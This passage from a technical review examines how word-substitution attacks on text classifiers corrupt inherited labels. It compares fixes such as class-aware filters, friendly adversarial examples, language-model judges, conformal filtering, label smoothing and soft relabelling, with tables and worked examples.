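Correcting the comparison cut TextFooler's success on AG News from 85% to 25% without raising either threshold. Developers who want fewer texts that drift in meaning should probably make this correction first. However, Hauser and colleagues did not have people rate the texts that survive the stricter settings, so the table shows how many attacks remain but not whether their labels are still correct.

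The TextAttack library's documentation page *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* recommends using human evaluation to set thresholds. A developer worried about labels should ask the evaluators to judge each example's class as well as its meaning.

### A filter that compares classes

PLAT, the phrase-level attack by Lei and colleagues, has a filter that estimates how typical the new words are of each class, and it uses no similarity threshold. In principle, this requires a separate masked language model (a network that predicts hidden words) fine-tuned on texts of each class. Lei and colleagues instead fine-tuned a single RoBERTa model with a class marker at the start of each text, so that changing the marker changes the class for which the model predicts words.

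The attack first uses a parser to find the phrases in a text and ranks them by how much the probability of the correct class falls when it hides them. It replaces the top-ranked phrase with a blank, and BART, a language model that can fill a gap with several words, proposes 5,000 fillings. The filter then scores each filling. It hides one word piece of the filling at a time and looks up the probability that the masked language model for class y gives to that piece in its context. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the filling under class y:

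$$L(x,b,y)=\prod_{k=1}^{m}P_y\big(z_k \mid x_b \setminus z_k\big)$$

Here b is the filling, $z_1,\dots,z_m$ are its pieces, and $x_b \setminus z_k$ is the altered text with piece $z_k$ hidden. The filter divides the likelihood under the original class by the highest likelihood under any other class:

$$R(x,b,y)=\frac{L(x,b,y)}{\max_{\tilde y\neq y}L(x,b,\tilde y)}$$

It keeps the filling if R is at least δ, which Lei and colleagues set to 1. Among the fillings that pass, the attack picks the one that most lowers the victim classifier's probability for the correct class. If the classifier still predicts the correct class, the attack moves on to the next phrase.

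The following likelihoods are made up. They are for fillings of "the acting is ___" in a review labelled negative.

| Filling | Likelihood, negative | Likelihood, positive | R | Kept at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wooden | 0.012 | 0.001 | 12 | yes |
| unskilled | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 8 | yes |
| hardly convincing | 0.006 | 0.0015 | 4 | yes |
| tolerable | 0.006 | 0.005 | 1.2 | yes |
| enthusiastic | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.1 | no |

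The filter keeps "wooden", which a strict similarity check would probably reject, and discards "enthusiastic". For "hardly convincing", suppose "hardly" has a probability of 0.03 under the negative class and 0.005 under the positive one, while "convincing" has 0.2 and 0.3. Although "convincing" is more probable under the positive class, the product of the two probabilities is four times higher under the negative class.

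With δ = 1, the filter can accept words that only slightly favor the original class, such as "tolerable". If both classes are equally common and the rest of the text gives no clue, the probability of the original class is R/(1 + R) by Bayes' theorem, or about 55% for "tolerable". A copied label "negative" would then be wrong about 45% of the time. The filter accepts the word because it compares R with a fixed threshold, not with the old word's R, which might have been 20 for "amateurish". Under these assumptions, a developer who wants the label to hold with 90% probability needs δ = 9. Lei and colleagues found that a larger δ may lower the attack's success rate, change more of the text and make it less fluent.

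Human ratings partly support the filter. People judged the original sentiment preserved in about 77% of answers for PLAT, compared with about half for CLARE and MAYA. On preserving meaning, PLAT was only slightly ahead of CLARE, with 39.8% against 33.3%. PLAT therefore seems to preserve the label, which a training set needs, much better than the rest of the content.

But the 60 volunteers saw each original review with its label and judged whether any modification reversed the sentiment of the modified part, instead of classifying the reviews. A change from "I love this place" to "I hate this place" counts as a reversal even if the rest of the review is full of praise, so the ratings may understate how many labels remained correct. Knowing the original label could have had the opposite effect.

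PLAT's success rate suggests that a class filter is much less restrictive than high similarity thresholds. The attack still succeeded on 98.4% of Yelp reviews and 95.7% of news texts. With only 10 fillings per phrase instead of 5,000, success on Yelp fell to 38.8%. A larger search is also more likely to find the filter's mistakes, because a filling that reverses the sentiment and gets past the filter will usually change the classifier's answer.

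The filter also learns accidental associations between words and classes from the dataset. If a harmless synonym happens to occur mostly in positive reviews, the filter may reject it in a negative one, even though that text could help correct a classifier with the same false association. The filter could discard many useful texts this way, since Hauser and colleagues found that most replacement words on AG News were more frequent in another class than in the text's own.

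Lei and colleagues note that fine-tuning the language model requires many labelled texts and that the attack is slow. Altering 100 Yelp reviews took about 160 minutes on one graphics card, so 10,000 would take about 11 days.

### Stopping one word short

A simpler method uses the classifier itself as the filter. In *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022) run an ordinary word-substitution attack and then restore the last word it replaced, so that the classifier gives the correct answer again. They call the result a friendly adversarial example. It lies close to the decision boundary, the line between texts the classifier assigns to different classes, but is still on the correct side.

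They compared the two kinds of text by fine-tuning BERT only on altered SST-2 film-review phrases with their original labels. Training on ordinary adversarial examples gave nearly 100% accuracy on the training data but about 15% on unaltered test phrases. Training on friendly examples gave about 93% test accuracy, the same as training on the original phrases.

The 15% accuracy is far below the 50% that guessing would achieve, and random label errors would not produce that. The likely reason is that an attack succeeds only when a text's label contradicts the first classifier's answer. A new classifier can fit a set of such texts by learning to answer the opposite of the first one, whether or not the labels are right, so the 15% does not prove that the labels are bad. Since the first classifier was right on 92.4% of ordinary phrases, a classifier that always gave the opposite answer would be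 right on 7.6%.

The damage nearly disappears when developers add altered texts to the originals, as most do. The table shows BERT's accuracy on SST-2 phrases, both unaltered and under TextBugger, an attack that changes words and spelling. FreeLB++ is a version of the embedding-space method FreeLB that takes more search steps and does not limit the size of the perturbation.

| Texts added to the originals | Clean, ordinary training | Under attack, ordinary training | Clean, FreeLB++ | Under attack, FreeLB++ |
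|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 38.5% | 93.4% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial | 92.2% | 42.0% | 90.9% | 51.5% |
| Friendly | 92.7% | 44.4% | 92.7% | 53.8% |

With ordinary training, clean accuracy was half a point higher with friendly texts than with adversarial ones (about four of the 872 test phrases). The gap grew to 1.8 points with FreeLB++, so friendly texts helped most when combined with embedding perturbations. Zhu and colleagues call this combination geometry-aware training. It perturbs the word vectors of both the original and the friendly texts and adds the losses on both to the loss on the unperturbed originals. On IMDb it reached 59.0% accuracy under TextFooler attacks, compared with 49.8% for FreeLB++ alone and 34.6% for ordinary adversarial data augmentation.

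It is less clear that friendly examples have better labels, because no readers checked them. The rule should remove many reversals, since a good classifier tends to change its answer when the class changes. If an attack swaps "amateurish" for "enthusiastic", putting the word back removes the false label. But it also restores the original review, so the example adds no new training data. This may happen often. When Hauser and colleagues attacked the Yelp training set with TextFooler, 26% of the altered texts differed from their originals by only one or two words.

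Putting back the last word also undoes genuine errors. If the classifier wrongly changes its answer at "unskilled", the friendly text no longer contains "unskilled", and the new classifier never trains on the mistake. If an earlier substitution reversed the meaning and the classifier missed it, the reversal stays in the text, which then has the wrong label. The boundary also shifts as the new classifier trains, but Zhu and colleagues generate the friendly texts only once, to save time. They acknowledge that this could make the method fail.

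Even so, the friendly texts improved robustness slightly more than the adversarial ones did. Using milder examples therefore does not necessarily mean giving up robustness, at least on this dataset and against these attacks.

### Language models as judges

A developer can also have a large language model classify each altered text and keep only those that still get the label inherited from the original text. How well this works depends on how reliably the model recognises when a substitution has changed a text's class.

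Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, measured this on counterfactuals, which are texts deliberately edited to change their label. Five open language models wrote the edits for AG News, SST-2 and SNLI, using two methods. Fifteen models then acted as judges, and 90 native English speakers labelled 45 edited texts for each combination of writer, method and dataset. Wang and colleagues compared the share of labels that had changed according to each judge with the share that had changed according to people.

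Even the best judges were off by 22.78 percentage points on average, and the direction of the error depended on the task. In SST-2 edits that the model Qwen2.5-7B wrote with one method, people found a changed sentiment in 62% and the judges in 84% to 88%. In its news edits, people found a changed topic in 80% and the judges in 31% to 62%. As filters, such judges would discard many correctly labelled reviews and let mislabelled news reports through. Wang and colleagues describe the sign of their differences the other way round, but the rates they list for people and judges on the 45 texts confirm the directions given here.

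The human answers are not a perfect standard either. On SNLI, annotators judged that every edit had changed the label, for all five writers and both methods, but agreement between them was only moderate (a kappa of 0.55). Wang and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed the annotators. Comparing overall shares can also hide disagreement, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. The large language models among the judges date from 2024 and January 2025 and are much weaker than the best ones now, so current judges may well do better.

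Agreement with people also depended on the type of judge. The judges that agreed best with people were most often models that came from a different family than the model that wrote the texts and had not been trained on the dataset. BERT and RoBERTa classifiers fine-tuned on the dataset most often agreed least with people, even though they were generally the most accurate on ordinary texts. This may be a problem for PLAT's filter and for friendly examples, which both rely on models fine-tuned on the dataset.

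But the judges that agreed most with people did not always produce the best training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a new BERT classifier on 500 original texts plus edited ones that the judges had labelled. When trained with Qwen2.5-7B's news edits, the classifier reached 88.1% accuracy on the ordinary test set using the fine-tuned BERT judge's labels, and between 83.1% and 85.7% using labels from the large language models. They suggest that the judge's similar architecture helped. Its labels may have been easier for another BERT model to learn, whether or not readers would agree with them.

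A judge's errors do more harm when few labels are wrong to begin with. Suppose a judge catches 80% of the label-changing texts and wrongly rejects 10% of the others. These two rates are made up, but the shares of wrong labels are the earlier estimates for short reviews.

| Attack | Wrong labels before filtering | Wrong labels after filtering | Correct texts lost per wrong label removed |
|---|---|---|---|
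| BAE | 43% | 14.4% | 0.2 |
| PWWS | 18% | 4.7% | 0.6 |
| TextFooler | 4% | 0.9% | 3.0 |

The judge lowers the noise in every case, but with TextFooler it removes three correctly labeled texts for each mislabeled one. The correctly labeled texts it removes are unlikely to be a random sample, because word substitutions that fool BERT sometimes also fool the language model acting as judge. The filter therefore tends to remove the hardest correctly labeled examples, which are the most useful for training the classifier.

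### Calibrating a cheap judge

Strong judges take a lot of compute to run on a whole training set, and weak ones make more mistakes. In *Filtering with Confidence*, Wu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combine strong and weak judges using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a small set of checked examples to choose a cut-off with a known error rate.

In their main text experiment, GPT-4.1 nano added five different sentences to each of 853 descriptions of medical symptoms. The 4,265 new texts inherited the diagnosis of the original as their label. A cheap model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the quality of every new text from 0 to 1, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 500 of them, made from 100 descriptions. For each of these 100 originals, the method finds the lowest cut-off on the cheap score that would keep out the bad texts:

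$$S_i=\inf\Big\{s:\ \big|\{k:\hat A_{ik}\ge s,\ A_{ik}<\lambda\}\big|\le\rho\Big\}$$

Here $\hat A_{ik}$ is the proxy score of the k-th text made from original i, $A_{ik}$ is its strong score, λ = 0.5 is the lowest acceptable strong score, and ρ = 0 is the number of bad texts allowed per original. Suppose five texts have proxy scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 and strong scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The second and fifth texts are bad. To keep both out, the cut-off has to exclude a proxy score of 0.8, so $S_i$ is 0.8 and only the first text passes. This also excludes the third and fourth texts, which are acceptable.

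The simplest version of the method sorts the 100 values and uses the 91st smallest as the cut-off for all other texts. For a new original, there is then at least a 90% chance that the cut-off lets through no text the strong judge would reject. Because some texts are harder to judge than others, Wu and colleagues adapt the cut-off to each original, using the values from similar texts, but this makes the guarantee only approximate.

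Adding generated texts with this adaptive filter raised the precision, recall and F1 score of a small BERT-type classifier by up to three points over training without added texts, averaged over 20 runs. Wu and colleagues tested the method on classifying diagnoses, topics of scientific abstracts and emotions in Twitter messages. Unfiltered texts helped only with the diagnoses. The gains were small when the generated texts varied little, and Wu and colleagues expect little benefit where real data are plentiful or the generated texts are uniformly good.

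Their experiments did not include word-substitution attacks, which would make the task harder. The guarantee holds only if the checked texts resemble the rest, so a developer would have to calibrate on texts from the same attack rather than on ordinary paraphrases. It also covers only agreement with the strong judge, so any reversal that this judge misses would go undetected. Developers could avoid that problem by having people judge the calibration texts. Five readers for each of 500 texts would give 2,500 answers, fewer than the roughly 3,800 that Dyrmishi and colleagues collected in the first part of their questionnaire.

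## Label smoothing and corrected labels

A developer can keep every altered text and change the target the classifier trains towards, instead of removing doubtful texts. Label smoothing makes every label less certain by the same amount, while relabelling gives each text its own new target.

### Softening every label

For a task with K classes, label smoothing replaces the one-hot label y with

$$y^{LS} = (1-\alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

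The smoothing factor α, between 0 and 1, is the share of probability that the formula takes from the assigned class and spreads evenly over all classes. With α = 0.45 and two classes, the assigned class gets 0.55 + 0.225 = 0.775 and the other class gets 0.225. With four news topics, the assigned topic gets 0.6625 and each of the others 0.1125.

A variant called adversarial label smoothing gives the whole share α to the class that the classifier currently finds least likely. With α = 0.45, a science report whose least likely class is sport would get a target of 55% science and 45% sport. This may make a classifier harder to attack, but it does not correct the label, because a word swap that changes a report's topic will usually change it to a plausible one.

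The value 0.45 comes from *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2022), which used it for most of its experiments. With two classes, it gives the right average target if 22.5% of the labels are wrong, which is close to the 22% estimated for altered short reviews. Yang and colleagues did not choose 0.45 for this reason, and the match is not a finding of their study.

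By the same arithmetic, a two-class set with a share p of wrong labels needs α = 2p. An estimated 43% of the reviews altered by BAE have wrong labels, so they would need an α of 0.86. For TextFooler the estimate is 4%, so α would be 0.08. Original reviews would need little or no smoothing, so a developer who trains on both original and altered reviews should use a separate α for each.

Smoothed targets can be correct on average but wrong for individual reviews. If every altered review has become slightly ambiguous, so that 22.5% of readers disagree with the old label, the smoothed target equals the true distribution. If instead 22.5% of the reviews have completely reversed their sentiment and the rest have not changed, smoothing moves each wrong label 0.225 closer to the truth and each correct label 0.225 further away. Because there are more correct labels than wrong ones, the average total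 variation distance between target and truth rises from 0.225 to 0.349.

Smoothing can still limit the damage in the second case. For each example, the training step pushes the score of the assigned class by an amount proportional to its target minus its predicted probability. The classifier gave "the acting is enthusiastic" a 37.7% probability of being negative. With the wrong one-hot label "negative", this difference is 0.623, and with the smoothed label it is 0.398, about a third smaller. The push falls to zero when the probability reaches 77.5%, so training does not drive the classifier toward certainty in the wrong answer. As with flooding, the training loss cannot fall to zero, but here the limit (0.53) applies to each text separately.

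### Smoothing BERT on ordinary texts

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT for three passes over ordinary training data, with and without smoothing, and attacked up to 1,000 test texts per dataset with TextFooler, BAE and SemAttack. TextFooler and BAE use only the classifier's outputs, while SemAttack also uses its gradients. The table gives the results for BERT in percent, without smoothing and with α = 0.45, averaged over three runs.

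| Dataset | Clean accuracy | TextFooler success | BAE success | SemAttack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.97 → 92.09 | 96.38 → 88.92 | 57.11 → 53.42 | 86.41 → 54.05 |
| AG News | 94.83 → 94.67 | 88.26 → 77.47 | 74.83 → 62.82 | 52.65 → 30.49 |
| Yelp | 97.73 → 97.70 | 99.32 → 92.90 | 55.35 → 45.14 | 93.55 → 36.17 |
| SNLI | 89.56 → 89.23 | 96.50 → 96.15 | 74.95 → 74.82 | 99.11 → 91.94 |

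With BERT, smoothing lowered the attack success rate in every case and hardly changed clean accuracy. It still gave little protection against TextFooler. On SST-2, for example, BERT's accuracy under attack rose only from about 3% to 10%. DistilBERT's results were similar, although on Rotten Tomatoes TextFooler succeeded slightly more often against the smoothed version (95.9% versus 94.9%). With ALBERT, another relative of BERT, smoothing helped on AG News but raised BAE's success rate on SST-2 from 60.2% to 65.0%.

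On AG News, label smoothing with α = 0.1 gave most of the gain, and TextFooler succeeded on 78.4% of texts at that setting. Yang and colleagues found no further improvement above α = 0.45. Adversarial label smoothing, which they tested on AG News and SNLI, did about as well as standard label smoothing.

The gains were usually smaller when the test texts came from a different dataset than the training texts. For a BERT classifier trained on Rotten Tomatoes and tested on SST-2, TextFooler's success rate stayed at 90.9%. It fell from 99.6% to 98.3% with training on SST-2 and testing on Yelp, and from 94.8% to 92.8% with training on SNLI and testing on MNLI, but clean accuracy on MNLI also fell by 1.3 points. SemAttack was again the exception in one case, as its success rate fell from 95.8% to 68.2% with training on SST-2 and testing on Yelp.

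Yang and colleagues also report that smoothed classifiers were less confident in their mistakes. With smoothing, BERT's average confidence when TextFooler fooled it on SST-2 fell from 78.4% to 63.6%. Some of this drop follows from the training target, which is 77.5% confidence on every text.

These experiments don't test whether smoothing helps with wrong inherited labels, because the training sets contained no altered texts. Yang and colleagues suggest combining smoothing with adversarial training in future work. The lower attack success rates may also include cases where the classifier kept its answer but should have changed it. In one of their SST-2 examples, BAE turned "at once half-baked and overheated" into "at once warm and overheated". This fooled the ordinary BERT classifier, while BAE found no successful attack on the smoothed one. But "warm" is often praise in a film review, so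 a reader might not call the new phrase negative.

### Does low confidence only hide the errors?

A classifier can seem robust because an attack has trouble finding the texts that would fool it, even though those texts still exist. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* by changing only a classifier's confidence. They divided its class scores by a temperature T before the softmax step. A temperature below 1 raises the classifier's confidence and a temperature above 1 lowers it, but the predicted class stays the same for every text.

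TextFooler ranks words by how much the predicted probability changes when each one is removed. Suppose the score for "negative" exceeds the score for "positive" by 4 on an unaltered review, by 3.8 without the word "acting" and by 1 without "amateurish". The probabilities of "negative" are then 98.2%, 97.8% and 73.1%, so the attack starts with "amateurish". At a temperature of 0.01, a computer rounds all three to 100%, so TextFooler cannot rank the words.

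Raina and colleagues then gave the attacker a simple countermeasure, which is to use a temperature to rescale the outputs to a sensible confidence, search for adversarial texts with the rescaled outputs and try these texts on the original classifier. The attacker can fit the temperature on ordinary labelled texts or, more slowly, search for the temperature at which an attack does the most damage. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of DeBERTa classifiers on Rotten Tomatoes under TextFooler.

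| Classifier | Clean accuracy | TextFooler, no rescaling | Temperature fitted on ordinary texts | Temperature found by attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96 | 17.82 | 17.80 | – |
| Made overconfident | 88.96 | 54.35 | 17.82 | 17.82 |
| Made underconfident | 88.96 | 20.98 | 21.89 | 17.82 |
| Trained with DDi-AT | 87.90 | 56.54 | 18.36 | 18.88 |

The overconfident classifier's apparent gain disappeared entirely. The last row shows that such a false gain can arise by accident. DDi-AT is an adversarial training method that perturbs embeddings, and its gradient-rescaling step left the classifier almost 100% confident in every answer. Other gains were real. Adding texts altered by DeepWordBug, an attack that changes characters, raised accuracy under TextFooler to 22.4%, where it stayed after rescaling.

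Label smoothing makes classifiers less confident, so the underconfident row is the relevant one. On Rotten Tomatoes, the illusion was small, about three points. On AG News, however, lowering the confidence raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 59.2%. Smoothing also reduced TextFooler's success most on AG News in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. The parallel is only suggestive, because Raina and colleagues pushed confidence down almost to the level of guessing, while a smoothed target on AG News still gives the assigned topic a probability of 66%.

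After smoothing, SemAttack succeeded on only 36% of the Yelp reviews, while TextFooler, which has less information about the classifier, still succeeded on 93%. Most of the reviews could still be attacked successfully, so SemAttack's success rate may have dropped more because the gradients became less useful than because the classifier improved. The two attacks allow different replacements, which could also explain part of the gap.

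Label smoothing changes the network's weights as well as its output scale, so some of the gain may well be real. Raina and colleagues did not rescale a classifier trained with label smoothing. Rescaling one and attacking it again could test this. The temperature should be chosen by running attacks at different values, because fitting it on ordinary texts did not work for the underconfident classifier.

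*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences for text classifiers, cites both studies and lists smoothing and temperature scaling among the effective methods. It treats the two findings as compatible but does not answer the objection. The temperature scaling it refers to is Raina and colleagues' own defence, which trains the classifier at a high temperature and then uses it at the normal one. On Rotten Tomatoes, training at T = 200 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% after rescaling and lowered clean accuracy by one point. The defence failed on the full AG News dataset, where accuracy under attack fell from 29.5% to 23.5% at T = 20, but it helped when they used only 10,000 of the texts.

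High-temperature training is close to the opposite of label smoothing. It keeps the one-hot target, so the network has to push the class scores far apart to reach it. With a smoothed target of 77.5%, the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by only 1.24. The success of one method is therefore little evidence about the other. According to *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025), high training temperatures also made image classifiers much more robust to gradient-based attacks that aim for any wrong class. Extreme confidence can obstruct such attacks.

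### Soft targets in adversarial training

Image researchers have tried the combination that Yang and colleagues left for future work. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* tested targets that mix the copied label with another network's predictions. *Soften to Defend* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) mixed the label with the network's own earlier predictions, and *NoiLIn* (Zhang and colleagues) flipped labels at random. All three studies trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks. A large drop in this accuracy between its best point in training and the end indicates robust overfitting.

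| Study | Target during training | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* | copied one-hot label | 47.4% | 41.4% |
| | fixed mixture with predictions | 48.8% | 46.3% |
| | fitted mixture with predictions | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | copied one-hot label | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| | label smoothing | 48.4% | 44.6% |
| | mixture with earlier predictions | 51.2% | 50.2% |
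| Zhang and colleagues | copied one-hot label | 48.1% | 43.3% |
| | label smoothing | 48.6% | 43.4% |
| | random flips, redrawn every pass | 48.7% | 47.9% |

Plain smoothing halved the drop in one study and had no effect on it in the other, possibly because the studies smoothed by different amounts. Yu and colleagues gave the assigned class 82% of the probability, and Zhang and colleagues gave it 90%. Mixing the labels with predictions in a fixed proportion more than halved the drop, and the three remaining methods left a drop of one point or less.

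### Random errors that change at every pass

NoiLIn adds random wrong labels and redraws them before every pass. It starts by mislabeling 5% of the training images. When accuracy under attack on a validation set begins to fall, it flips more labels, up to a limit of 60% in the experiment shown above.

These flips produce the same average loss as smoothing, because cross-entropy weights each class's loss by its target probability. A label that is wrong in a random 10% of passes gives the same average loss as a fixed target with 90% on the assigned class. Yet the flips prevented overfitting and smoothing did not, even when Zhang and colleagues increased the smoothing on the same schedule as the flips (accuracy still fell from 48.7% to 45.2%). The difference must come from the variation between passes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this variation acts like more varied training data, but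 acknowledge that they cannot explain the benefit rigorously.

This fits the earlier distinction between fixed and changing errors. Wrong labels that altered texts inherit are fixed errors, so NoiLIn's success does not mean they are harmless.

Random flips might protect against fixed errors. Zhang and colleagues permanently corrupted between 5% and 50% of the CIFAR-10 labels, then trained with and without additional flips. The network with flips did better at every level. But the flips fall on correct and wrong labels alike. If they change 30% of the labels at each pass in a two-class task, a mislabelled review still has the wrong label in about 70 passes out of 100.

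BERT-type classifiers also train for far fewer passes than these image networks, which trained for 120. Over the four passes that Yoo and Qi used, a flip rate of 30% would leave 24% of the texts with the same label throughout. Random flips would have little time to take effect, although the network would also have less time to memorise.

### Targets fitted to each example

Uniform smoothing gives "wooden" and "enthusiastic" the same target. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* instead takes the predictions of a network that has already gone through adversarial training, since its main theory implies that these approximate the true class probabilities. The new target for an altered input x′ is

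$$\lambda\, f(x';T) + (1-\lambda)\,\tilde{y}$$

Here f(x′; T) stands for the first network's probabilities at temperature T, ỹ for the copied label, and λ for the weight given to the predictions. The temperature corrects overconfident or underconfident predictions, and the copied label helps where the first network is wrong. The paper proves that a suitable T brings the target closer to the truth for inputs that the first network classifies correctly. It also proves that a suitable λ does this for inputs that the first network misclassifies, if one class has a true probability of at least 50%.

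The method sets T and λ by minimising the loss on altered validation images, which gave T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8 on CIFAR-10. With these values, the "enthusiastic" review, which the classifier scored as 62.3% positive, would get a target of 47% positive instead of 0%. A better classifier that scored it as 95% positive would produce a target of 70% positive. Both targets are much closer to a reader's view than the 22.5% positive that uniform smoothing gives.

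Accuracy under attack fell by 2.4 points between its peak and the end of training with the fixed values T = 2 and λ = 0.5 from earlier work, but by 0.25 points when the two values were fitted. The fitted targets also almost removed the drop on two other image datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

Yu and colleagues avoid the need for a first network. Their method, self-guided label refinement, mixes the copied label with a running average of the network's own predictions:

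$$\tilde{p}_t = m\,\tilde{p}_{t-1} + (1-m)\big[\lambda f(x) + (1-\lambda) f(x')\big]$$

In this formula, t counts the updates, m sets how slowly the average changes, and λ balances the predictions for the unaltered image x and the altered image x′. The average includes predictions from before the network became overconfident. Yu and colleagues also gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images a random label. With one-hot labels, the network eventually reached almost 100% accuracy on this training set, so it had memorised the wrong labels too. With the refined labels, its training accuracy stayed below the share of labels they had left untouched.

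Too much softening lowers accuracy, however. When the predictions made up 20% of the target, the network correctly classified 83.5% of unaltered images and 54.9% of attacked ones. When they made up 80%, the figures were 69.1% and 48.3%.

More recent work suggests that a target's confidence matters separately from its correctness. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, trained small image networks on the predictions of larger robust ones. The strongest of four large networks resisted 73.7% of AutoAttack's attempts, but the small network trained on its predictions resisted only 44.1%. Another large network resisted 56.9%, and the small network trained on its predictions resisted 52.2%.

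The stronger teacher was very confident, and its predictions on attacked images usually matched the true label. But the small network it taught lost 5.4 points of accuracy under attack by the end of training, compared with 0.15 points for the network with the less confident teacher. When Lee and Chung gradually mixed the true labels into a less confident teacher's predictions, the small network's results also became less stable. Confident targets can bring back robust overfitting even when they are correct, which agrees with Lee and Chung's later mathematical model. The success of soft targets therefore remains weak evidence that the original labels were wrong.

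Lee and Chung trace the problem to images whose perturbations fool the small network but not the large one. They gave these images less weight in training, which improved accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

### Relabelling altered texts

The results for fitted targets and random flips all come from images, and word substitution creates difficulties that images do not have. Adversarial data augmentation usually adds only texts on which the attacked classifier changed its prediction. If the same classifier then supplies the new labels, its predictions will contradict the inherited labels of all these texts, whether the substitution reversed the meaning, as "enthusiastic" did, or only caused a misclassification, as "unskilled" did. Softening the label of the "unskilled" review would weaken the training signal it was added to provide.

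A second classifier is a better source of corrected labels, but its mistakes will overlap with those of the first. Raina and colleagues used TextFooler to attack an ordinary DeBERTa classifier, then tested the altered texts on one trained at a high temperature. The second classifier's accuracy was 46.9%, compared with 87.6% on unaltered reviews. Since TextFooler rarely changes a text's true class, most of the answers counted as wrong were probably real errors.

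Refining labels with a network's own predictions has a different weakness. The formula of Yu and colleagues includes the prediction for the unaltered input, which is reasonable if a picture keeps its class when an attack changes it. For the "enthusiastic" review, the unaltered input is "the acting is amateurish", and including its prediction pulls the target back towards the wrong label. The running average also works only if early predictions are better than the labels. That was true for BERT with random errors, but much less so when errors followed particular words, because BERT learned those errors about as fast as correct labels.

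The method fits the temperature and mixing weight on a validation set. If the altered texts in that set inherited their labels from the originals, the method will also fit the errors in those labels, so a developer would need readers to label the validation texts. This takes far fewer labels than relabelling the training set, since the method fits only two numbers.

A language model acting as judge could relabel the texts instead of filtering them. The made-up judge from before correctly flags 80% of the label-changing texts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. In a two-class task, relabelling means switching every flagged text to the other label.

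| Attack | Wrong labels before | After filtering | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 43% | 14.4% | 14.3% |
| PWWS | 18% | 4.7% | 11.8% |
| TextFooler | 4% | 0.9% | 10.4% |

For BAE, relabelling leaves about as much noise as filtering but keeps all the texts. For TextFooler, it more than doubles the number of wrong labels, because the judge's false alarms far outnumber the real errors. With this judge, relabelling reduces noise only if more than 11% of the labels are initially wrong. A developer could soften the labels of the texts the judge flags instead of flipping them. This would limit the damage from false alarms but leave part of each real error in place.
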